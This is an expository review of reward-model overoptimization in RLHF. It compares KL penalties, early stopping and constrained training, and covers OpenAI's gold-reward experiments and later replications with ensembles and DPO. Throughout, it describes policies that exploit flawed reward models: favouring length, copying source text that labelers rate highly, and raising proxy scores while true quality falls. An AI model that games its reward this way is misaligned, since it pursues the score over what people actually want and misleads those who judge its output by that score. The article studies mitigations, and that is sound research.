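# KL penalties, early stopping and constrained RLHF as mitigations for reward-model overoptimization

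## Reward models, overoptimization and ways to limit it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their output. People compare responses, a reward model learns from the comparisons to predict which response they would prefer, and the language model then trains to earn high scores from the reward model. The method is useful when nobody can write the goal as a formula, such as what makes a summary good or an answer helpful. But the reward model only approximates the preferences of the people who made the comparisons, and a language model that trains against it for long enough tends to find responses that score well but that people would not choose.

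Overoptimization means training past the point where a higher score still goes with better output. The proxy reward, which is the score that training maximizes, keeps rising, while true quality rises at first, peaks and then falls. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized model does get better at what the reward model measures, but the reward model measures quality imperfectly. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that help no more than plainer ones, and rare tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) repeated because they happen to raise the score. The general pattern is known as Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes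 a target.

Developers can limit overoptimization by penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point (a KL penalty), ending training early, or capping a reward at the level where it stops being informative.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Much later work builds on the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions. Contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model is the reference policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the language model, and its actions are its outputs.

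The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. The reward model is a language model whose last layer gives way to one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y. For each pair, with y_w the preferred response and y_l the other, training minimizes the loss

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The difference between two scores is therefore the log odds that a person prefers the first response. A difference of 0 predicts an even split, a difference of 1 predicts a preference 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 predicts 88%. Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model.

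The reward model's loss depends only on differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' answers averaged zero, whereas an earlier OpenAI team rescaled its rewards to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A reward of 3, or a penalty measured in units of reward, therefore can't be compared across papers without conversion.

Reward models match human preferences only loosely. In the InstructGPT work, labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on four groups of labelers predicted those labelers' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the choices of a held-out fifth group with 69.6% accuracy.

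The last step is reinforcement learning, for which Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each cycle, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. PPO then makes responses that scored better than expected more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how far each update can move the policy from the version that wrote the batch. No person judges the responses during this step, so if the reward model overrates some kind of response, the policy will produce more of it until someone checks the output. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can collect comparisons on the new policy's output and fit a new reward model, but the reward model stays fixed within a run.

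The 2022 recipe is now one part of a longer process. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Lambert also describes recipes up to 2026 with more stages, more specialized models and little agreement among developers. A Bradley–Terry reward model is still the usual tool for qualities that no program can check.

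### KL divergence and the penalized objective

To say how far training has moved a policy, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy. For a given prompt it is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

the sum running over all possible responses y. In words, it is the average, over the responses the new policy writes, of the log of how much likelier each has become.

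Suppose the reference policy answers some prompt with A half the time and with B half the time, and that after training the policy answers A 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A policy that always answered A would stand at ln 2, about 0.69 nats. Had the reference policy given A only one time in a hundred, always answering A would come to ln 100, about 4.6 nats. Large divergences thus go with responses that the reference policy hardly ever gave. (Strictly, KL divergence is not a distance: exchange the two policies in the 90% example and the answer is 0.51.)

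KL divergence is an imperfect measure of how much training has changed a policy in ways that matter. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting any reward, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal while adding little divergence.

The KL penalty subtracts this divergence from the reward, so that training maximizes

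E[r] − λ·KL(π‖π_ref).

Here E[r] is the policy's average proxy reward, and the coefficient λ (β in most papers) sets how much reward the policy must gain to offset each nat of KL divergence from the reference policy. In practice, implementations subtract the penalty from the reward at each token the policy generates.

This objective has an exact solution. The best policy is the reference policy with every response reweighted by its reward:

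π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

with Z a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In the example, let A score 1 and B score 0. With λ = 1, the optimum answers A 73% of the time, at 0.11 nats. With λ = 0.455, it is the 90% policy. As λ shrinks towards zero, A takes over entirely.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof that π* maximizes the objective for any coefficient λ. Writing the whole objective as one average, E[r(y) − λ·log(π(y)/π_ref(y))], and substituting the formula for π* gives λ·log Z − λ·KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when π equals π*.

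It follows that no other policy at the same divergence has a higher average proxy reward. If one did, it would have the same penalty and a higher reward, so it would score higher than the optimum, which is impossible. This guarantee covers only proxy reward. The policy with the most proxy reward at a given divergence may not have the best true quality there, because that depends on where the reward model errs, which cannot be derived from the algebra.

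The guarantee also applies only to the end point of training, which real runs may not reach. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) estimated the best attainable reward at each KL divergence for a small model by drawing many samples from the reference policy and reweighting them with the formula. Their PPO runs of two million episodes reached much lower rewards than this estimate, and longer training largely closed the gap. Two runs with the same λ but different lengths can therefore produce quite different policies.

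Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/λ) is the evidence, and the optimum is the posterior. The smaller λ is, the stronger the evidence and the larger the update. On this reading the penalty would be needed even with a flawless reward model, because a policy that maximizes reward alone puts all its probability on the single best response (or on several, if they tie) and loses the variety of the original model. Reduced overoptimization is therefore only one possible reason that a penalty improves a model. Korbak and colleagues concede that the Bayesian view offers limited help in choosing settings such as the coefficient.

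### Penalty, stopping rule, constraint

With a KL penalty, the developer chooses a coefficient before training starts. The penalty on each response is this coefficient times the log ratio between policy and reference. The coefficient stays fixed during training, but the final divergence depends on how the optimization proceeds. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same coefficient and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare.

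Early stopping does not change the training objective. The developer monitors a quantity during training and ends the run, or returns to an earlier checkpoint, when it crosses a threshold. The quantity may be the KL divergence, the number of steps, the score from a separate reward model or human ratings. The proxy reward is unsuitable because it keeps rising after quality has begun to fall. Before training, the developer therefore needs either the right threshold or a way to measure quality during the run, and human ratings are slow and expensive to collect.

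With a constraint, the developer fixes a level and the penalty coefficient changes during training to maintain it. Ziegler and colleagues did this for divergence because it had varied widely between their runs. After each update, they compared the current divergence with a target, 6 nats for one task and 10 for another, and raised the coefficient if divergence was too high or lowered it if it was too low, by at most 2%. A Lagrange multiplier, the standard tool for constrained optimization, adjusts a coefficient in a similar way, and the constraint can also apply to a reward. In the dialogue experiments on composite rewards, each component has a cap at its proxy point, the value beyond which increasing it lowers true quality. This method requires finding the proxy points first and tracking every component separately during training.

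The penalty coefficient, stopping threshold and constraint level are all guesses unless the developer already knows something about how training affects true quality. The methods can also produce different policies. A converged run with a KL penalty gets the highest proxy reward possible at its divergence, while an unpenalized run stopped at the same divergence may get less. The penalized policy would be better if the reward model were accurate, but any extra reward that comes from the reward model's mistakes is worthless. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) takes the view that in practice explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen divergence.

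PPO's limit on each update already acts as a mild penalty on divergence from the *previous* policy, and Gao and colleagues note that this also slows drift from the reference policy. This complicates any such comparison, because even a PPO run with λ = 0 has some restraint on drift.

### Gold rewards and the three gaps

Finding the peak of true quality requires measuring it at many points, in many runs, precisely enough to detect small differences. This quickly becomes expensive with human raters. Gao and colleagues give this as the reason for replacing them with a gold reward, which is the score of one reward model, usually a large one, that the experimenters treat as the truth. The gold model labels pairs of responses, a proxy reward model learns from those labels, and the policy trains against the proxy. The experimenters can then score every checkpoint with the gold model at almost no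 cost and plot gold reward against divergence.

Ziegler and colleagues had built a simple version in 2019. Their mock labeler was a classifier of Amazon reviews that always chose the text with the more positive sentiment. Using 20,000 to 60,000 of its choices, they trained a policy that performed nearly as well as one trained with PPO directly on the classifier's score.

A reply under leogao's online summary of the OpenAI results lists three gaps between a score and what people want. Separating these gaps makes it clearer what such an experiment can miss.

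- **From training to deployment.** The reward model learned from one range of text, and it and the policies trained on it are less reliable outside that range. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may go on favoring length well past the point where it helps.
- **From data to reward model.** The reward model does not capture even its own data perfectly, as the accuracy of around 70% for InstructGPT's labelers suggests.
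- **From intent to data.** People's recorded choices may not reflect what they want, or what the developer wanted from them. InstructGPT's labelers, for one, were not the users who had written the prompts and had to infer what those users meant.

Ziegler and colleagues encountered the last gap when they trained a model to write summaries. Their labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The model had mostly learned to copy, using whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. The summaries were usually accurate as a result, but the researchers suspected that labelers were checking for copying because it was quick, and they acknowledged a mismatch between the quality they wanted and what the labelers judged. They used a KL penalty throughout training. Such a penalty can help with the gap between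 training and deployment by keeping the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on, but it can't distinguish a labeler's shortcut from a considered judgment.

A gold-reward experiment reproduces the mismatch between proxy and labels, and some of the proxy's errors on unfamiliar text. It omits the gap between what people intend and what the data captures, because the gold model's labels are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They also warn that reward models resemble one another, so the results may not transfer to real settings. If the proxy and gold models share an error, a policy could exploit it without lowering the gold score.

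In a small direct test of a synthetic stand-in from the 2019 experiments, people preferred a policy trained on real human choices to one trained on the review classifier in 77% of cases. A classifier of product reviews is a cruder substitute than a reward model fitted to human comparisons on the same task, so the result is weak evidence of how well better substitutes work. Still, much of the quantitative evidence on penalties, stopping and constraints comes from synthetic gold rewards, while developers release models to people. This raises the question of whether the rules found with those rewards hold when people are the judges.

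## The 2022 OpenAI experiment in which a KL penalty acted like early stopping

In 2022, Gao and colleagues reported the best-known finding from experiments with synthetic gold rewards, that a KL penalty has no benefit beyond that of early stopping. They trained a policy with several values of the penalty coefficient λ and found that its gold reward depended only on how far it had moved from the reference policy. If this holds in general, developers don't need to search for a good λ and can just decide when to stop training. But the finding comes from one comparison, and the researchers were less confident in it than in their other results.

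### The synthetic setup

Gao and colleagues used the InstructGPT prompts and GPT-3 models throughout. In most experiments the reference policy was a model of 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the InstructGPT demonstrations. The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. (Two smaller ones did little better than chance, and the researchers dropped them.)

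The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of the policy's responses, and the researchers kept a tenth of them for testing. The label always marked the response with the higher gold score as better, however small the difference, so the labels overstated the gold model's confidence. The researchers corrected for this by rescaling each proxy's scores. They also shifted all scores so that the reference policy's average score was zero, and divided the gold scores by their standard deviation.

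The researchers then trained policies against the proxy reward models with PPO. They set the KL penalty coefficient, λ, to zero in every experiment except the one that tested the penalty. They left most of PPO's settings at their defaults and warned that other settings might produce different trends.

### The gold-reward curve and its peak

With d = √KL, gold reward in the reinforcement learning runs followed

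R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The first governs how quickly gold reward rises, and the second how strongly further divergence pulls it back down. The researchers used the square root because KL grows with the square of a small change in the policy, which makes d behave more like a distance.

They arrived at the formula by trial and error. It can't be right very close to the reference policy, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but that version predicted the later part of the runs substantially worse. Replacing log d with a power of d adds a third constant, and in the best fits the power was so small that the curve was nearly logarithmic anyway. The original formula has since fit data from another setting well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied it to methods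 that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL.

To find the peak, differentiate R with respect to d. The slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak lies at

d = exp(α/β − 1).

Putting this back into the formula gives a peak gold reward of β times that d.

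With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.48, or a KL of about 20 nats.

| KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 1.79 |
| 40 | 6.32 | 1.66 |
| 60 | 7.75 | 1.40 |

A run that stops at 4 nats and one that continues to 60 end up with similar gold rewards, though the second has a much higher proxy reward. At about 148 nats, the policy's gold reward falls back to its starting value.

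The curve is fairly flat near its peak, so a stopping threshold only needs to be roughly right. For any α and β, stopping at half the ideal KL gives about 5% less than the peak reward, and stopping at twice the ideal KL gives about 8% less.

Choosing even a roughly correct KL threshold may be hard, because the position of the peak depends exponentially on α/β. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41 and raises the gold reward there from 1.79 to 2.24. Gao and colleagues found that α was nearly the same for all proxy sizes, while β fell steadily as the proxy grew. A threshold chosen for a small reward model would therefore stop training too soon with a larger one. Policy size mattered much less, though the researchers tried only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but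 its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

### Why gold reward rises and then falls

In a simple model, the proxy reward is the gold reward plus random noise, so training selects partly for real quality and partly for luck. If the gold reward and the noise are independent and normally distributed, the real share of any gain in proxy reward is the gold reward's variance divided by the total variance, or half if the two variances are equal. Gao and colleagues call this effect regressional Goodhart, after a taxonomy of the ways a measure can fail as a target.

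Noise of this kind makes gold reward rise more slowly than proxy reward, but it can't make gold reward fall. The researchers attributed most of the fall to the reward model's unreliability on unfamiliar text, which they call extremal Goodhart. On their reading, noise explains the gap between α and the slope of the proxy reward, and unfamiliar text explains most of β. When a commenter under leogao's summary doubted that the effects separate so neatly, the reply defended the split only for simple noise and agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

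The square root in the formula has a more general explanation. Suppose that the gold rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution. Responses that score s standard deviations above the average are rare, with a frequency of very roughly exp(−s²/2). A policy that always gives such responses must have a KL divergence from the reference policy of about the log of one over that frequency, or s²/2 nats. A KL divergence of K nats therefore allows a gain of about √(2K) standard deviations. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that this is an upper limit in a model where the reference policy chooses without regard to reward.

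They also prove a limit that comes from the data. A reward model's M training comparisons contain at most 2M responses, and no policy can reliably pick out good responses beyond the best of those. This caps the gain at roughly √(2 log M) standard deviations, or less if few of the comparisons are relevant to the prompt. Together, the two limits imply that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M only from 6.4 to 12.6, so with 500 times the data, the KL budget should about double.

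Gao and colleagues found no clear relation between their constants and the amount of data, except that more data was better and that reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested their own formula, which uses √(log M), where M is the amount of data, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, log M explained 99.0%, and M explained only 57.1%. This is good evidence that returns to data diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for √(log M) specifically, although it did fit better than log M for the larger proxies.

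Aouad and colleagues chose among responses from the reference policy, or reweighted them by exp(r/λ) as the ideal penalized policy would, without training any policies. Their result therefore describes what a KL penalty could achieve with perfect optimization. They leave policy training and human preferences to future work.

### The test of the KL penalty

Gao and colleagues used a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each and varied only λ. Without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, but it leveled off with the stronger penalties. When they plotted gold reward against KL, the curves for the different values of λ overlapped. The penalty affected how far along the curve a run went but did not measurably raise or lower the curve.

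The penalty acted like early stopping in that penalized and unpenalized runs followed the same KL–gold frontier. In the invented example, a penalized run that settles at 20 nats has a gold reward of 1.79, and so does an unpenalized run stopped at 20 nats. If the penalty is too weak and the run settles at 60 nats, the gold reward is 1.40, the same as for an unpenalized run at 60 nats.

At the same KL, the penalized runs had higher proxy rewards than the unpenalized runs, and therefore a larger gap between proxy and gold. Suppose the unpenalized run in the example has a proxy reward of 2.6 at 20 nats and the penalized run has 3.0. Anyone who looked only at proxy reward would choose the penalized policy, but its extra 0.4 is entirely reward-model error. Gao and colleagues gave this larger gap as their reason for leaving the penalty out of their other experiments.

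Even if the two methods share a frontier, they are not equally easy to tune. An unpenalized run passes through every point on the curve, so a developer who can measure quality needs only one run to find the peak. A penalty needs a new run for each λ, and the result may depend strongly on the choice. At the optimum of the penalized objective, λ equals the proxy reward that one more nat would add. Gao and colleagues saw proxy reward grow roughly in proportion to √KL at higher divergences. If it grows as c√KL, one more nat adds c/(2√KL), and setting this equal to λ gives

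KL = (c/2λ)².

Halving λ therefore quadruples the final divergence. In the example, setting λ to half its optimal value would take the run to 80 nats and a gold reward of 1.11, whereas setting it to twice that value would leave the run at 5 nats and a gold reward of 1.52. This calculation assumes that training converges. A developer who has to guess λ does better to guess high. Unlike early stopping, a penalty with a well-chosen λ holds the policy near the peak without anyone having to watch for the right moment to stop training.

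### How far the researchers trusted the result

Gao and colleagues write that the finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that control training. They said on the forum, when asked for details, that they had some evidence of other settings "not leading to this behaviour", but had also seen it in other environments. They were less confident in this result than in the others.

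Another commenter asked whether the researchers had quantified the equivalence. They had not, and claimed only that the gold curves in the plot overlapped. The commenter also asked how far a penalized policy is from an unpenalized one stopped at the same KL, which would show whether the two had learned similar things, but the researchers did not have that figure. The experiment is therefore evidence that the two policies get equal gold scores at the same KL, for one policy size and one proxy size. It is not evidence that they behave alike in other respects, such as the variety of their answers or their performance on tasks that the gold model does not score.

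In the OpenAI runs, a higher KL penalty meant that training took more steps to reach a given KL, but it did not improve the gold reward at that KL. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, which the researchers used to measure exploitation. Lambert agrees in his textbook that a higher penalty may require more steps, but he states that it reduces overoptimization at a given KL, which is close to the opposite of what the runs showed.

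A more recent experiment supports the OpenAI result. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against the scores of a 14-billion-parameter judge, with a separate 120-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. The KL penalty weights were 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All the policies exploited the training judge in similar ways, and no weight measurably improved the gold-standard score. This shows that the penalty can fail to help in a newer setting, but it is weaker support for the claim about a shared frontier, which requires comparing policies at equal divergence.

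### Why the policies differ when their gold scores agree

Because average proxy reward depends only on the policy, two policies with the same KL but different average proxy rewards must give different responses, even when their gold rewards match. A commenter under leogao's post found this "pretty shocking", since from the gold curves alone, one would expect both kinds of training to lead to about the same policy.

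Part of the difference follows from the objective, since no policy at the same KL can have more proxy reward than the penalized optimum. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves the converse, that for every cap on KL there is a λ whose optimum is also the best policy under that cap. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) adds that the optimum for a given λ is unique. An unpenalized run that stops at the same KL must therefore either reach exactly that policy or have a lower proxy reward, and the runs at OpenAI had a lower one.

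But why had the unpenalized runs not found it? Under ideal conditions they would have. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, work out the path of a policy that always moves in the direction of steepest improvement, with steps measured by how much they change the policy's probabilities. After training for a time t with coefficient λ, the policy is

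π_t(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(s·r(y)) / Z, with s = (1 − e^(−λt))/λ.

As training continues, s approaches 1/λ, and the policy approaches the penalized optimum. As λ shrinks to zero, s approaches t, so stopping an unpenalized run at time t gives exactly the policy that a penalty of 1/t would eventually produce.

In the earlier example with answers A and B, a policy trained for one unit of time without a penalty chooses A 73% of the time, and a run with λ = 1 ends up at the same percentage. Early stopping and the KL penalty are equivalent in this ideal case, so both the proxy curves and the gold curves should overlap. In OpenAI's experiment the proxy curves didn't overlap, so real PPO must depart from the ideal path. This is expected because PPO learns from a limited sample of responses, limits each update, and adjusts network weights that all responses share, so it can't set the probability of each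 response separately.

leogao guessed that the extra training steps were to blame. Runs with a higher penalty take many more steps to reach the same KL, and those steps might "do something weird". The ideal path also has penalized runs taking longer. To reach 73%, the run without a penalty needs 1 unit of time, a run with λ = 0.455 needs 1.33, and one with λ = 0.9 needs 2.56. On the ideal path the extra time makes no difference to the policy. In a real run it gives PPO more chances to find responses that the proxy overrates while the penalty holds total divergence down. The 2019 experiments of Ziegler and colleagues fit this account, since longer training there brought PPO much closer to the highest reward attainable at a given KL.

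PPO's limit on each update also restrained the runs with λ = 0. Gao and colleagues write that they do not know why this indirect restraint appears to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests that the form of the restraint may not matter as long as there is some, and counts both early stopping and PPO's limit as implicit KL regularization. That would explain why the gold curves matched, but not why the proxy curves differed.

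These explanations are compatible. The objective explains why more proxy reward was available at the same KL, and the extra steps may explain how the penalized runs reached it. Neither explains why the additional proxy reward brought almost no improvement in real quality. Separating the two explanations would require varying the number of steps while holding λ and KL fixed, for example by changing the learning rate. The researchers' remarks about hyperparameters suggest that the outcome could well change.

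### Whether a better reward model would break the equivalence

The commenter who was surprised by the proxy curves also argued that the equivalence can't hold in general. A very large proxy trained on plenty of data would be almost the same as the gold model. In that case, if penalized runs get more proxy reward per nat, they should also get more gold reward per nat, and the KL penalty would beat early stopping. The commenter accepted that a proxy much weaker than the gold model is more realistic.

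leogao replied that the difference might disappear from the other side. If the extra proxy reward comes only from exploiting the proxy during the additional steps, then a sufficiently good proxy would leave nothing to exploit. Penalized and unpenalized runs would have the same proxy reward at each KL as well as the same gold reward, and the equivalence would survive.

The commenter and leogao agree that the proxy and gold curves must converge as the proxy improves, but they disagree about which curve moves. With a perfect proxy, no policy can score higher than the penalized optimum at the same KL, so early stopping can at best match it. It does so only if unpenalized PPO stays close to the optimum at each KL when the reward is accurate, and the short runs of the 2019 experiments give some reason to doubt that. The commenter's prediction seems more likely for short runs and leogao's for long,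 well-tuned ones. Repeating the test with proxies of several sizes would help to decide, but Gao and colleagues varied λ with only one proxy size.

This argument implies that the rule may be least reliable for the best reward models. A developer with a weak reward model has little to gain from the extra proxy reward that a penalty brings, but with a strong reward model, some of that extra reward may reflect real improvement.

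### Why KL does not measure optimization across methods

Gao and colleagues also studied best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The reference policy generates n responses to a prompt, and the proxy selects the one with the highest score. The KL of this procedure depends only on n and equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 nats for n = 60,000.

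Gold reward followed a different curve here, R(d) = d(α − βd), with its own constants. This formula was better tested than the other because the researchers chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, then used it to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, and it also needed more KL before it overoptimized. One reason is that KL counts every change in the output, useful or not. Suppose the reference policy opens half its answers with a greeting and training happens to make it do so every time. That change alone adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, even if greetings affect neither reward model's score. Best-of-4 sampling uses slightly less, 0.64 nats, and all of its KL comes from choosing higher-scoring responses. A policy with twenty such independent changes is almost 14 nats from the reference without being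 any better or worse.

A KL threshold that works for best-of-n therefore doesn't show where a PPO run should stop. The methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward. Even then, reinforcement learning at first had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward than best-of-n did, but later reached a higher peak gold reward.

The same problem affects the test of the penalty. Comparing runs at equal KL is fair only if they use KL in the same way, and the proxy curves show that they did not. At equal proxy reward, a penalized run has a lower KL than an unpenalized one, so its gold reward is lower before the peak and higher once both runs are past it. The highest gold reward a run can reach is the same with or without the penalty, and this form of the equivalence is more useful to someone choosing between a penalty and early stopping.

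KL also measures only how far a policy has moved, not in which direction. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as a last resort because it limits the damage a flawed proxy can do without repairing the proxy. Methods that restrict the direction of movement have done better in their developers' own tests. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) presents a method that restricts the policy to the kinds of response the reward model can evaluate. This method avoided overoptimization at divergences where KL penalties failed. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a method that suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable reached a higher peak gold reward than any KL coefficient tried.

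Changing the penalty during training can also help. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares a fixed λ with one that shrinks in stages, and with periodically replacing the reference policy with the current one. The shrinking λ did notably better than the fixed one, and replacing the reference did better still. With a 1-billion-parameter model trained to summarize, allowing more steps between replacements also gave more gold reward for the same KL. The frontier that Gao and colleagues could not shift by changing a fixed λ is therefore not a limit on KL penalties in general.

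## Repeats of the experiment with open models

Gao and colleagues used closed models, so other researchers had to rebuild the experiment with open ones to study overoptimization themselves. Three such projects, from 2023, 2024 and 2026, were designed to test other remedies, but each also varied the strength of a KL penalty, so they offer some evidence on whether a penalty does more than early stopping.

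### Equal steps and equal KL

How strongly a result bears on the 2022 claim depends on what the researchers held equal. For example, two runs could follow the invented gold-reward curve from before, which peaks at 20 nats. After the same number of steps, the unpenalized run has reached 60 nats and a gold reward of 1.40, while the penalized run has reached 20 nats and 1.79. The penalized run has the higher gold reward at equal steps, but stopping the unpenalized run at 20 nats would also have given 1.79. If training had ended sooner, with the unpenalized run at 20 nats and the penalized run at 4, the unpenalized run would have had the higher gold reward.

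Comparing the runs at equal KL removes this effect of speed. If the penalized run had a gold reward of 2.0 at 20 nats and the unpenalized run had 1.79, they would be on different frontiers, and the 2022 claim would be false for that setup. If the penalized run only had a higher final score after a fixed amount of training, the claim could still be true.

### Ensembles of reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) followed the OpenAI design most closely. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a family of open language models. The proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. Human raters often disagree, but the OpenAI labels contained no random errors, so the researchers also made a version of the training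 data with 25% of the labels flipped.

"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" tests whether combining the scores of five reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds, reduces overoptimization. Suppose four of them give a response a score of 2 and the fifth wrongly gives it 7. The average is 3, so the error still raises the reward. Worst-case optimization takes the lowest score, 2. Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a multiple of the variance, which is 4 here, from the average, so a weight of 0.5 gives 1. Under the last two methods, a response gets a high reward only if the reward models agree on it.

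With a single reward model and noisy labels, overoptimization disappeared only at a KL coefficient λ of 0.2, which made the final gold reward much lower. Without a KL penalty, both conservative ensembles reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty with a λ of 0.01 eliminated it with almost no loss of gold reward.

For the single reward model, a λ of 0.01 also gave the best final gold reward, even though it was too weak to prevent the decline. A gold-reward curve that never declines is therefore not necessarily a good result, because a strong penalty can prevent the decline by keeping the policy from reaching the peak.

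Coste and colleagues compared final scores after 3,000 steps of PPO in each run. They also plotted gold reward against KL, but they based their conclusions about the size of the penalty on the final scores. The number of steps clearly affected the results. With the 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, the policy moved so slowly that they doubled the training to 6,000 steps, and the advantage of the ensembles became clearer.

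Their KL values are also hard to compare with OpenAI's. They estimated KL as half the average squared log ratio between the two policies, which is accurate only when the policies are close. If a policy always gives an answer that the reference policy gave 1% of the time, the true divergence is 4.6 nats, but the estimate is 10.6.

In one longer test, with noisy labels and a λ of 0.01, the ensembles' gold reward stayed close to its best level for 10,000 steps. The researchers concluded that ensembles remove the need for early stopping. That convenience comes from a better reward, so the test doesn't show that a KL penalty improves on early stopping when the reward stays the same.

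Training five reward models and keeping the one with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons, the usual measure of quality, would not have selected the best one. In the best-of-n experiments, the reward model with the highest loss did not lead to overoptimization, while others with lower losses did.

### Direct training on preferences

Direct preference optimization (DPO) dispenses with the separate reward model. It starts from the formula for the best penalized policy and solves it for the reward. This gives r(y) = λ·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), plus a constant that is the same for all responses to a prompt. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

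−log σ(λ·log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − λ·log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))),

which trains the policy directly on pairs of responses. The coefficient λ still sets the strength of the KL penalty, but it can't be zero, because the loss would then be the same for every policy. An experiment with DPO can compare weak penalties with strong ones but can't include an unpenalized run.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports results for DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of λ each. The policies were Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and they summarized Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. GPT-4 was used instead of people to choose between each summary and the one in the dataset.

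Win rates for all three methods rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with a small λ, which allowed large divergences, mostly did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as KL kept rising. Overoptimization can therefore occur without a separate reward model, and before the policy has trained on any comparison twice.

At the same λ, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL than the larger ones and began to overoptimize almost at once. IPO kept KL lower than DPO. The DPO loss keeps falling as the difference between its two terms grows, so training can keep increasing divergence when the data always favor one response. IPO uses (difference − 1)², which is smallest when the difference is 1. With IPO, the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no overoptimization.

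To test whether the models were just exploiting a preference for long answers, the researchers also added a length correction to the training of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. This moved the frontier between KL and win rate, but win rates still rose and then fell, and the researchers thought the correction might even make overoptimization worse. At low KL, the corrected model did worse than the standard one.

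A tight limit on KL did not prevent reliance on length either. The researchers used a response's length alone to predict how much more likely training had made that response. This worked better for smaller models and for runs with smaller KL budgets. The researchers suggest that a policy with little room to change learns the simplest patterns in the data first. A strong penalty may therefore reduce how much a policy changes overall while increasing the share of that change due to a shortcut.

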